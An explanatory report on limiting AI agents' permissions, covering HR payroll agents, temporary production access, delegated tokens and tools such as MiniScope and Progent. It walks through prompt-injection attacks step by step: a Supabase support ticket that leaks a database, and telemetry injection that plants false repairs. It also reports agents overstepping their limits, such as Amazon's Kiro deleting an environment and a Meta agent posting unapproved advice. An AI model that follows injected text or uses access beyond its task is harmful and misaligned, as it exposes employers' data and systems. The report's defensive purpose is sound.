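Criminals already put considerable effort into redirecting one person's wages. In October 2025 Microsoft described attacks on US universities by a group it calls Storm-2657. The attacks involved no AI agents. The group used phishing emails and fake login pages to steal employees' passwords and one-time codes. It then logged in to the victim's profile in Workday, a widely used HR system, and replaced the bank account for their salary. Workday emails employees about such changes, so the group set up a rule in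 the victim's mailbox to delete the warnings.

From March 2025, Microsoft saw the group use 11 compromised accounts at three universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes similar attacks by another group on employees in Canada.

Microsoft gives no total for the stolen wages, but a hypothetical example shows how much more an attacker could steal through an HR agent. Suppose each employee takes home $4,000 a month. Thieves who redirected the pay from 11 individual accounts would get $44,000 on the first payday. An attacker who controlled an agent with permission to edit the bank details of all 1,000 employees at an organization could redirect $4 million.

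The larger theft would be harder to hide. Storm-2657 could delete the warnings because it controlled each victim's mailbox. If an HR agent changed 1,000 accounts, the warnings would go to 1,000 mailboxes that the attacker didn't control, and somebody would probably complain before payday. Automatic warnings are a useful control, as long as the agent can't switch them off or change the addresses they go to. An attacker could still change only a few accounts on the evening before payday. A waiting period of several days for new bank details would give those employees time to object.

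The employer could also remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and have employees enter their own after logging in. Thieves could still attack employees one at a time, as Storm-2657 did, but each compromised account would expose only one salary.

### A colleague who asks for salaries

A colleague can ask a shared HR agent for information directly, without hiding any text. If the agent reveals a salary the colleague has no right to see, it acts as a confused deputy. The agent needs access to pay records to answer legitimate questions, so it has to distinguish a manager who may see a salary from a colleague who may not.

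Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested whether a model can do this by following written rules. They created a fictitious company and asked models questions about its staff. Each prompt contained the access rules, the record of the employee the question was about and the records of five other employees. A model could fail by leaking a salary or by refusing someone who had a right to see it. Performance varied a lot between models, and models leaked information even though the records were short and neatly structured.

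A follow-up, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, improved small models' performance by up to 21.7% with extra training. It also gives a formula for how much better than chance an attacker can guess a secret:

advantage = (P − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

Here P is the chance of a correct guess and G is the number of possible answers. Suppose a company has five pay bands, and a colleague who knows someone's job title can guess their band correctly 60% of the time. The advantage is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. No restriction on the agent can reduce that advantage, because the colleague doesn't need the agent to make the guess. An employer should therefore measure how much the agent adds to what colleagues could already work out.

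The paper also derives an upper limit on the advantage when developers train a model with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. This limit is less useful for HR because the proof covers records in the training data, whereas an HR agent usually looks up salaries in a database while answering.

Roy and colleagues tested a related problem, in which insiders without the necessary authority asked a screening model to override a decision. The same request is legitimate when an HR administrator makes it. In their design, the application identifies the user and sends that user's permissions to the model, regardless of what the user claims in the chat. Together with clear rules in the prompt, this reduced the success rate of unauthorised requests from about 65% to 1%.

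An employer can avoid even that 1% for salaries in a database by having the agent search with the permissions of the person asking. Salaries that person isn't allowed to see then never reach the model, so no wording can extract them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes the same solution for a booking assistant whose user asks about a friend's appointments, supposedly to plan a surprise party.

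Free text is harder to protect because one HR document might contain public job descriptions alongside performance reports on people in several departments, while its permissions apply to the whole file. If the employer blocks access to the file, managers can't ask the agent about their own staff. If the employer allows access, the model has to filter out sentences each manager may not see, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Storing each employee's report in a separate file takes more work, but ordinary permissions can then control which reports each manager sees.

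## Agents for engineers with temporary production access

Production means the live systems that customers use, not the copies where engineers build and test changes. At an online shop, it includes the web servers, the payment service and the database of real orders. An engineer who can change production can take the shop offline or copy every customer's address, but usually needs that power only when something breaks. With just-in-time access, the engineer has it only then.

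Suppose the shop's website starts returning errors at 2 a.m. The engineer on call has an agent that reads logs, looks for the cause and carries out repairs. The night might go like this:

1. The engineer requests a role that can reconfigure and restart the web servers.
2. The engineer gives a reason, usually the number of the ticket that describes the problem.
3. A colleague reads the request and approves it.
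4. The access system adds the engineer to the role for two hours.
5. The engineer and the agent work on the servers while the system logs their commands.
6. After two hours the system removes the engineer from the role, even if nobody asks it to.

The agent works in the engineer's session, so it can do anything the role allows until the role expires. (A company could also give the agent a temporary role of its own, with fewer permissions.)

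### Google's limits on its own engineers

Temporary access is much older than AI agents. Unix administrators have long used sudo to run one command at a time with high permissions, so that a mistyped deletion at any other moment does less harm. Google (2024) compares its system, "access on demand", to a time-limited sudo for production. Google's engineers are normally eligible for a role without being members of it. To join, they must give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval, and their membership typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. For the most critical services, a security team later audits every grant.

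Google tries to make even these grants rare. In the conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) described the underlying rule that every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail. They wanted to guard against typing errors and commands pasted into the wrong window, as well as malicious engineers and stolen credentials. As an illustration, they calculated that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has less than a 1.4% chance of causing at least one, but 100 such teams have more than a 75% chance.

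Most of Google's engineers send commands to a "safe proxy" instead of logging in to a server. The proxy checks the command against a policy, waits for a second person's approval if the command is risky, then runs and records it. Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated.

The 2019 rule doesn't fit AI agents well. Czapiński and Wolafka preferred automation to people because a team has to fix a script's mistake only once, while people keep joining and leaving the team. That makes sense for a script that does the same thing every time, but an agent chooses its commands after reading text, some of which may come from an attacker. A company therefore shouldn't let an agent change production freely just because it counts as automation. It would be safer to send the agent's commands through the same proxy and approvals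 as a person's.

### Two hours, fifty times a year

Suppose the engineer gets 50 two-hour grants a year. Access is then open for 100 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a thief who steals the engineer's login and tries it once, at a random moment, has about a 1.1% chance of finding the role open. The rest of the time, the thief would need a colleague's approval. With standing access the login would always work, so by this measure just-in-time access removes almost 99% of the risk.

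The benefit shrinks if the attacker can wait. Fifty grants a year is about one a week, so malicious software on the engineer's laptop might have to stay hidden for only a week or so. The benefit also shrinks if the attacker doesn't care whose access they use. In a team of 14 engineers who each get 50 grants at independent times, at least one grant is open about 15% of the time. In a company with 1,400 such engineers, an average of 16 grants are open at any moment.

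The effects of temporary access can last after it expires. Google warns that someone with direct access to a production service could steal credentials or gain a persistent foothold. If an attacker gets an agent to install a tampered program during the two hours of access, the program may still be running months later.

Agents add a timing problem because engineers request access in response to a ticket or an alert, then have the agent read that ticket and the surrounding logs. If these contain an attacker's text, the agent reads it while the temporary role is active. Reading them before requesting access doesn't help if the same agent session continues, because the text is still in the model's context.

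Let s be the share of hostile texts that arrive with the incident behind a request, and w the share of the year when access is open. If the other texts arrive at random times, the chance that access is open when the agent reads a hostile text is

s + (1 − s) × w.

With w at 1.1%, the results are:

| Share of hostile texts that arrive with the incident | Chance that access is open |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
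| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% |

These shares are hypothetical, but an attacker can raise the real share by writing to places that engineers check during incidents. An attacker who can cause an incident can also trigger a 51st grant of access.

The checks on the reason and the approval may not help much. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend that software check the reason, so that an engineer can't just type a random ticket number. But an attacker who submits a ticket through the shop's support form creates a genuine ticket number. The approver may also see the same misleading evidence as the agent. Barrett and colleagues add that an engineer may not feel comfortable refusing a suspicious request from a manager or a senior colleague. At 2 a.m., with the shop offline, there would be even more pressure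 to approve.

Logs are more useful after an attack than during one. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry showing that someone opened an interactive session reveals little about what they did, and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. Auditing is even harder when agents run for hours. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping identifiers, hashes and labels that point to the full content, because logging all of it is expensive at scale.

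### A support ticket and a powerful key

In July 2025 General Analysis, a security company, showed how a customer's support ticket could make a developer's agent leak a database. The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor, and the database was hosted by Supabase, which provides databases for app developers. Developers can connect the two through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents access to tools.

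In the demonstration described in Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a customer could only create a ticket through a public form and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The developer's agent used a key called service_role. This key bypasses row-level security, the database rules that limit each user to particular rows (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*).

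The attacker posed as a customer and put instructions for an AI agent in a ticket. When the developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions and copied private data from elsewhere in the database into the ticket, where the attacker could see it. An agent with only the support worker's permissions could have read the same message but not the sensitive tables. Pomerium calls this a classic confused deputy and notes that nobody violated the database's permissions.

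The demonstration didn't use just-in-time access, but a temporary key probably wouldn't have prevented the failure. If the developer had requested two hours of access to investigate that ticket, the key would have been valid when the agent read the message.

A narrower permission would have helped more. Barrett and colleagues describe a check of whether the records an employee opens belong to the customer whose case the employee gave as the reason for opening them. In this demonstration, the check would have shown that an agent working on one customer's ticket was reading data that didn't belong to that customer. If it had run before the agent received the data, it could have prevented the leak.

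Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way. Supabase had added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow instructions in the results, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase also recommends that a person approve each of the agent's actions, but expects users to get tired of doing so.

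Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. Engineers can usually follow this while building software by using a development copy or anonymised records. It is harder to follow during an emergency, because a fault in production may not appear in the copy. Supabase admits that many people who build apps with AI have no separate copy and work directly on the live database.

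### Error logs that strangers can write

An outsider doesn't need a support form to put text in front of an engineer's agent. When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server often logs the address the visitor typed, which can contain whatever the visitor likes. Engineers use the word telemetry for such logs, together with performance measurements and records of how requests move through a system. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, showed that attackers can manipulate an agent through telemetry without any special access:

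1. The attacker scans the target's public website to learn, for example, which web server software it runs.
2. The attacker writes a false diagnosis and a matching repair. In one example, an outdated web server is supposedly causing errors, and the repair is to install a newer version from a source that the attacker controls.
3. A program sends many faulty requests with this text in the web addresses, form fields and other places that the server might log.
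4. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent.
5. The agent reads the logs, finds the false diagnosis and adopts the repair.

The attacker therefore both causes the incident and supplies the text. In the tests, the alert went off after more than 100 errors in a minute, and a program can easily produce that many. On a test social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 telemetry entries. At a company with just-in-time access, the engineer could truthfully cite the alert when requesting access, and the approver would see real errors.

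Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, five for each combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. An attack succeeded if the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and on average 90% did. The success rate was 96% against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. The most successful repair, at 93%, was to downgrade software to a version with a known security flaw. Engineers often respond to a fault by undoing a recent update, so this advice would have looked normal.

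The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections, three times each, on one of the easiest set-ups to attack. None worked, and in more than half of the runs the agent reported the text as malicious. The successful attacks gave the agent a wrong answer to the question it was already investigating, without telling it to abandon its task, much as the email about the steel supplier's new bank account did. Three tools for detecting prompt injections consistently missed these attacks.

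A human reviewer might miss them too. The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct.

The 90% figure comes from two models that are now old, and newer ones should be better at noticing that a username or web address has no reason to contain repair advice. Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, although the researchers checked 20 runs by hand and found no mistakes. The trials ended with the agent's repair, so they didn't measure how often an attacker would then break into the system.

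The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's text before the agent sees it. During set-up, it sends a harmless marker through the application's inputs and records where the marker appears in the telemetry. It then replaces anything in those places with a label such as "User#12". The agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors, but not what the user typed. The defence blocked every attack in the tests, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

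The defence works because engineers rarely need a stranger's exact words to repair a server. It would be much less useful for support tickets, since an agent can't help with a complaint it can't read. It can also fail if the set-up misses an input or the telemetry has no regular structure.

### Blocking changes but not reads

A company might let an agent read anything in production and block only the tools that change it. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 130 invented scenarios in which an agent helps run a computer network. Forty are routine, 80 contain an attack, and ten call for a change that has genuine approval.

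The attacks appear in tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages. Half are blunt orders to ignore company policy, and the other half are more believable claims, such as that a manager has already approved the change or that an emergency overrides the normal procedure. The agent chooses one of six simulated tools. Four are fairly harmless, such as one that fetches logs, but one changes the network's configuration and another reads a map of the network's internal structure.

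The researchers ran the 80 attacks on three small open-weight models, for 240 runs in total. They also tested four of the seven set-ups on the approved changes.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| The same instructions, repeated after the untrusted text | 21.7% | not tested |
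| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | not tested |
| A second model call that judges the action | 10.0% | not tested |
| Blocking the configuration tool | 5.0% | 0% |
| Checking a separate approval record | 0% | 100% |

Without a defence, the believable attacks succeeded 97.5% of the time and the blunt ones 67.5%.

Blocking the configuration tool cut unsafe actions from 82.5% to 5%. The remaining 5% was 12 runs in which the attack aimed to expose sensitive information about the network. The agent read the network map in all 12, as it had with no defence, because the tool for reading it was still available. With safety instructions in the prompt, it still read the map in 11 of the 12. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the result follows from the design, because blocking a tool that makes changes doesn't stop an agent from reading with another.

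Reading the map doesn't by itself send it to the attacker. In the Supabase demonstration, a read-only connection would have stopped the agent from writing stolen data into a ticket. But a read-only agent can leak data by other routes, as EchoLeak showed. Supabase offers a read-only mode but still considers prompt injection the main concern when that mode is on.

Google's safe proxies treat reading data as a risk, so commands that access data need a second person's approval, just like commands that delete it. Engineers don't need approval to list how much computing power a service is using. An engineer's agent could follow the same rules, although frequent approvals would slow down an investigation.

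The approval record was the only defence that stopped every attack and still allowed legitimate changes. When the agent proposed a configuration change, ordinary code looked it up in this record, which the attacker couldn't edit. The code allowed the change only if the record showed current approval, an open maintenance window, and the same tool, device and new configuration, so a fake approval in a ticket had no effect. In a separate test, the code accepted all ten valid changes and rejected all 90 that had a wrong or missing detail.

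Zero unsafe actions in 240 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. The models were small and fairly old, but that matters less here than for the other defences, because the code blocks an unapproved change whichever model proposes it. However, the record has to be correct. If an engineer approves a harmful repair because of a false diagnosis in the logs, the record will show a genuine approval and the code will allow the repair.

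### Two accidents at Amazon and Meta

Engineers' agents have also caused trouble without an attacker. Two such incidents show how an agent can end up with more power than anyone intended.

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites the same report as saying that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that peer review wasn't mandatory at the time.

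Amazon rejects that account and blames "misconfigured access controls", which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. The Financial Times' later article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, repeats the claim.

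The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and both accounts involve a role with broad permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer may keep an unnecessary permission for years without using it, while an agent that inherits the engineer's role may use it on the first day to finish its task. Some of the database agents that Kaya and colleagues tested similarly used an administrator's credential they had come across.

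Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A colleague who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon doesn't know what the agent will do with it, but would probably question a specific command to delete an environment. Barrett and colleagues also argue for approving narrow actions where possible, because the approver then knows much better what they are authorising.

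In the Meta incident in March 2026, an agent gave bad advice. The Information reported the incident from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee followed the advice, and for more than two hours engineers could access sensitive data they weren't authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, but said that "no user data was mishandled".

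The agent posted an answer on the forum, and an employee who acted on it changed who could see the data. The agent didn't need permission to make that change itself. In effect, it gained the permissions of anyone who trusted its answer. A permission graph covering only the agent's own credentials would not have shown this, so a company also needs to consider what the people who rely on the agent can change.

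Stricter limits on the agent could have stopped it from posting without approval, but they wouldn't have protected an employee who asked for the advice and then followed it. A check on the change itself would have been more reliable, for example a rule that a second person must approve any change that opens user data to a larger group. The rule would apply whether an agent, a colleague or an attacker suggested the change.

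Just-in-time access wouldn't have ended the exposure either. A two-hour grant would have expired on schedule, but the data would have stayed open until someone reversed the change.

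## Giving an agent narrower permissions than its user

A payroll clerk can edit the deposit details of 1,000 people because any of them might change banks. An agent handling one person's request needs to edit only one record. An employer can limit the agent to that record, but not if the agent logs in as the clerk.

### Three ways to connect an agent

In the simplest arrangement, the agent works in the clerk's logged-in session. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call this impersonation, because the payroll system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. (OAuth is a standard that lets people give an app access to, say, their calendar without revealing their password.)

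Sometimes many employees share an agent that has one powerful account. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent of this kind that helps developers across a company. A developer without access to a piece of source code can ask the agent to fetch it, and so can an attacker who has taken over any developer's account.

The employer can also give the agent its own identity and let the clerk delegate some rights to it for each task.

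| Arrangement | What an attacker gains | What the log can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the clerk's session | Everything the clerk can do | The clerk's account made the change, but perhaps not the clerk |
| Many employees share one agent account | Everything the shared account can do | The agent made the change, but not who asked |
| The agent has its own identity and delegated rights | Only what the clerk delegated | Which agent made the change, and for which clerk |

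A log can't prove that the clerk wanted the change, because the entry is the same whether the agent obeyed the clerk or a hostile email. But if the agent has its own identity, the employer can find everything it did and reverse it without touching the clerk's work.

Agents with separate identities can still be compromised together. In Microsoft's system for agent identities, a company can create many agents from one "blueprint". Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that the blueprint holds the login credentials while each agent holds its own permissions. Someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as all of its agents.

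### The overlap rule

The agent should be able to do something only if the clerk may do it, the agent's role includes it and the current task needs it. In set notation, the effective permissions are

E = U ∩ R ∩ T

where U is the user's rights, R is the agent's role and T is the scope of the task. Each permission is an operation on a particular resource, such as editing one person's bank details. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a similar design, with a ceiling for each role, a classifier that judges what the task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations.

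Suppose Priya, an employee, emails payroll to say she has changed banks, and a payroll clerk asks the agent to handle her message. The agent also serves the head of payroll, so its role gives it access to executives' bonus files that the clerk can't open.

| Permission | Clerk | Agent's role | Task | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Priya's message | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Read other mail sent to payroll | Yes | Yes | No | No |
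| Read Priya's pay record | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Read the other 999 pay records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change Priya's bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Change anyone else's bank details | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reply to Priya's work address | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Email people outside the company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Release the monthly payroll | Yes | No | No | No |
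| Read executives' bonus files | No | Yes | No | No |

Limiting the agent to the clerk's own rights keeps it from acting as a confused deputy and opening bonus files that the clerk isn't allowed to open. The limits of the agent's role also prevent it from releasing the payroll or emailing outsiders. Limiting it to the task removes the most access, because this excludes the other 999 employees' records.

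The hostile email in the opening example contained instructions to change every bank account and forward the latest statements. If an attacker got the same instructions into Priya's message and the model followed them, the agent could change only Priya's account and couldn't email the attacker. At the $4,000 monthly pay assumed earlier, the most an attacker could redirect on the next payday falls from $4 million to $4,000.

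An attacker who has broken into Priya's mailbox can still send the request to change banks, and all three sets permit the change. The attacker can also ask for a copy of her latest pay slip, which the agent can read and send to her address.

The protection also depends on how narrowly someone defines the task. If the clerk tells the agent to deal with the morning's mail, nobody knows in advance whose records the agent will need, so its permissions might have to cover all 1,000. It would be safer for ordinary software to create a separate task for each message and choose the record from the sender's verified address. An attacker using Priya's mailbox could then reach only Priya's record.

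### Tokens that name the clerk and the agent

The payroll service needs a reliable way to learn which agent is calling and for whom. The token exchange standard, also known as RFC 8693, provides one:

1. The clerk signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies the clerk.
2. The software sends this "subject token" to the company's authorization server, along with an "actor token" that identifies the agent. It also specifies the service and the permissions it wants.
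3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. The clerk's token may include a "may_act" field that names an agent allowed to act for the clerk.
4. The server issues a new token with the clerk in the "sub" field and the agent in the "act" field. The token can also specify the permissions, the service and an expiry time. In one of the standard's examples it lasts 60 seconds.
5. The payroll service checks that the token is genuine and current, reads both names and decides whether to allow the request.

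If the software leaves out the actor token, the new token names only the clerk, and the log can't show that an agent was involved. An employer that wants the log to name both the clerk and the agent therefore has to make the server reject any agent request without an actor token.

When an agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the token names the second agent as the current actor and keeps the first as history. Under the standard, the payroll service must ignore that history when it decides whether to allow a request, so the authorization server has to narrow the permissions at each handover.

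A token can also be broader than the task because it carries every requested permission at every requested service. If an agent only needs to read mail but requests "read" and "write" at both the mail and payroll services, it can also write to the mail service. Using a separate token for each service avoids this. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so the agent may keep its access after the clerk's session ends. A short expiry time limits how long that access lasts.

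Standards written specifically for agents are unfinished. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed identifying the agent when a user gives consent, but the draft expired in February 2026. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), followed in July.

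### What a hijacked agent can reach

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested delegated tokens, assuming that an attacker completely controls the model's output. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through injected text, and a compromised sub-agent.

They also examined three popular toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules of MCP, the tool-connection standard used in the Supabase demonstration. By default, the toolkits protected against none of the threats. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens, because each token works with only one server.

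Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a "broker" program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. It issues a narrower token at each handover, ties the token to the agent that receives it, and checks every action. The broker blocked all four threats in the researchers' scenarios and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to run a model.

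In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared token could take all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average. Both figures follow from the design, since the shared token allowed everything and the broker allowed only the delegated sub-task. Adding more systems doesn't increase what a compromised sub-agent can do with the broker, as long as its task stays the same size, and that result should carry over to a real company.

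The tests used scripted agents instead of a live model, so they don't show whether a real agent could finish its work with such narrow permissions. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The broker can't detect a forged request that falls within the delegated task, such as the one from Priya's mailbox.

### Microsoft's advice to companies

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. The agent's roles should match small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than a whole team's work. An agent that both investigates and fixes problems should have separate roles for reading and writing, with extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data.

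The agent keeps a minimal role most of the time and gets further permissions only while it needs them. For Priya's request, the payroll agent would start with permission to read her message and her record. It would then request a role that can change her bank details, use it once and lose it automatically.

As with engineers' temporary access, the agent may already have read a hostile message when it requests the extra role. The approval should therefore depend on evidence from outside the email, such as Priya confirming the change after logging in to the HR system.

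Microsoft also wants every downstream service to check the agent's identity, role and scope on each call, even if the program coordinating the agent has already checked them. Such a check in the service that sent the reset links could have caught the mistake that Meta blames for the Instagram takeovers.

The guidance lists what to log: the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time, the user it acted for, and an identifier that links each step to the next. Recording only the model's answers would not show an investigator what the agent did.

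Microsoft gives no measurements of how well these measures work, and it sells tools for managing agent identities. But its guidance plausibly describes how a well-meaning team can leave an agent with too much access. The team gives the agent a broad read-only role for a trial, adds write access when the agent starts fixing the problems it finds, and never narrows either one.

### MiniScope: permissions from existing documentation

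Somebody still has to work out which permissions a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, get them from documentation that services already publish. Gmail, for example, groups its operations into OAuth "scopes", such as one for reading mail, and lists the scopes that allow each operation. MiniScope works in four steps:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform.
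2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows all of them.
3. The user approves any new scopes for one operation, for the session or permanently.
4. A checker compares each call with the approved scopes. Only if the call passes does it add the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

The solver chooses x<sub>v</sub> = 1 for each scope v that it includes and 0 for the others, so as to minimise

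Σ cost(v) × x<sub>v</sub>

while covering every operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

This measure is convenient but crude, because a scope that allows ten harmless reads scores worse than one that allows a single deletion. An employer could weight the permissions differently. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the related problem that the smallest set of permissions for a task may not be unique. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solver's answer is unique.

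The solver still helped Zhu and colleagues find unnecessary permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading, which needed scopes covering 32 operations, but it requested scopes covering 50. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails.

MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the time an agent took. The demand on users' attention seems to be a bigger burden. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

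Zhu and colleagues didn't measure attack success or task completion. They expect legitimate tasks to run as before, because the agent's plan should stay within the approved scopes. MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within those scopes. In the payroll example, it could stop the agent from releasing the payroll but not from changing a colleague's bank details, because the scope for editing them would probably cover all 1,000 employees.

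### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses finer rules that also cover the details of each call. A rule could let the payroll agent change bank details only when the employee is Priya. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules, called a policy, from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

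A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A solver checks this by logic. Any other change needs approval, so a hostile email can't silently give the agent new powers.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the agent needs approval for more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the checker blocks the attempt.

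Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| The first policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both benchmarks. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi, He and colleagues don't report how much time Progent adds, although it makes at least one extra model call after each tool call.

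The 1.0% is impressive, but that set-up approved every expansion, so it didn't test the approval rule. The result mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies and that the checker enforced them. The 0% comes from a reviewer with strong security awareness who rejected malicious addresses, and a busy payroll clerk might not recognise an attacker's account number.

The tests also used fixed attacks on a model that is now old. More reassuringly, three kinds of attack designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly.

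An employer using Progent for payroll would have to be careful with permanent rules, because if one explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't consult the policy for the current task. In the AgentDojo tests, permanent rules allowed read-only tools that the researchers considered harmless. A similar rule for pay records would let the agent read all 1,000 of them during Priya's request, so the overlap rule would no longer hold.

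### Tasks that nobody can predict

An engineer investigating a website outage can't list in advance every file the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping, and the engineer may give it full access to restore the site.

One option is to expand an agent's permissions with approval, and Progent's 6% suggests that the interruptions can be rare. But that figure comes from benchmark tasks, and a long investigation may need many more expansions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter system for coding agents. The system predicts what the task needs and sets a limit on the agent's permissions before the agent reads any of the project's files, so hostile text in those files can't influence the limit. The agent can pass sub-agents only permissions within that limit. But a legitimate task fails if the prediction omits something it needs.

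This objection is much weaker for payroll. Most requests fall into a few familiar kinds, such as a new bank account, a missing payment or a tax question, so an employer can set the agent's permissions for each kind in advance.

### The work of writing policies

Detailed rules take time to write, and people make mistakes in them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees are only as good as its policies. The paper also warns that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The approval requirement now addresses this problem if someone reviews the requests properly.

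Models make mistakes when they choose an agent's permissions on their own. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the scopes for a task, commercial models chose the best ones 70–83% of the time and open-weight models 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' mistakes gave the agent too much access, which a user wouldn't notice because the task would still work.

The best reply is that much of the work can be reused or automated. A payroll department can use one template for changing any employee's bank details, and MiniScope's solver needs no hand-written rules. Software can also look for excess permissions in existing tools. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590 of the 68,312 "skills" checked, which are add-ons that teach agents to do particular jobs, could take actions beyond the user's task. Restricting them cut such actions by about 89% and still let the agents complete legitimate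 tasks.

### Permissions that combine

Two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read pay records can't leak them if it has no way to send anything out, and an agent that can email outsiders is fairly harmless if it has no secret information. In Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1, all ten runs of one scenario ended unsafely because the agent ran a script that sent out secrets, although no tool was unsafe by itself.

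The overlap rule can't express this kind of limit because it produces a list of allowed actions, and a list can't allow either of two actions but not both. To enforce that, the checking code has to keep track of what the agent has already done. Noyan's forbidden combinations are one way to add such limits.

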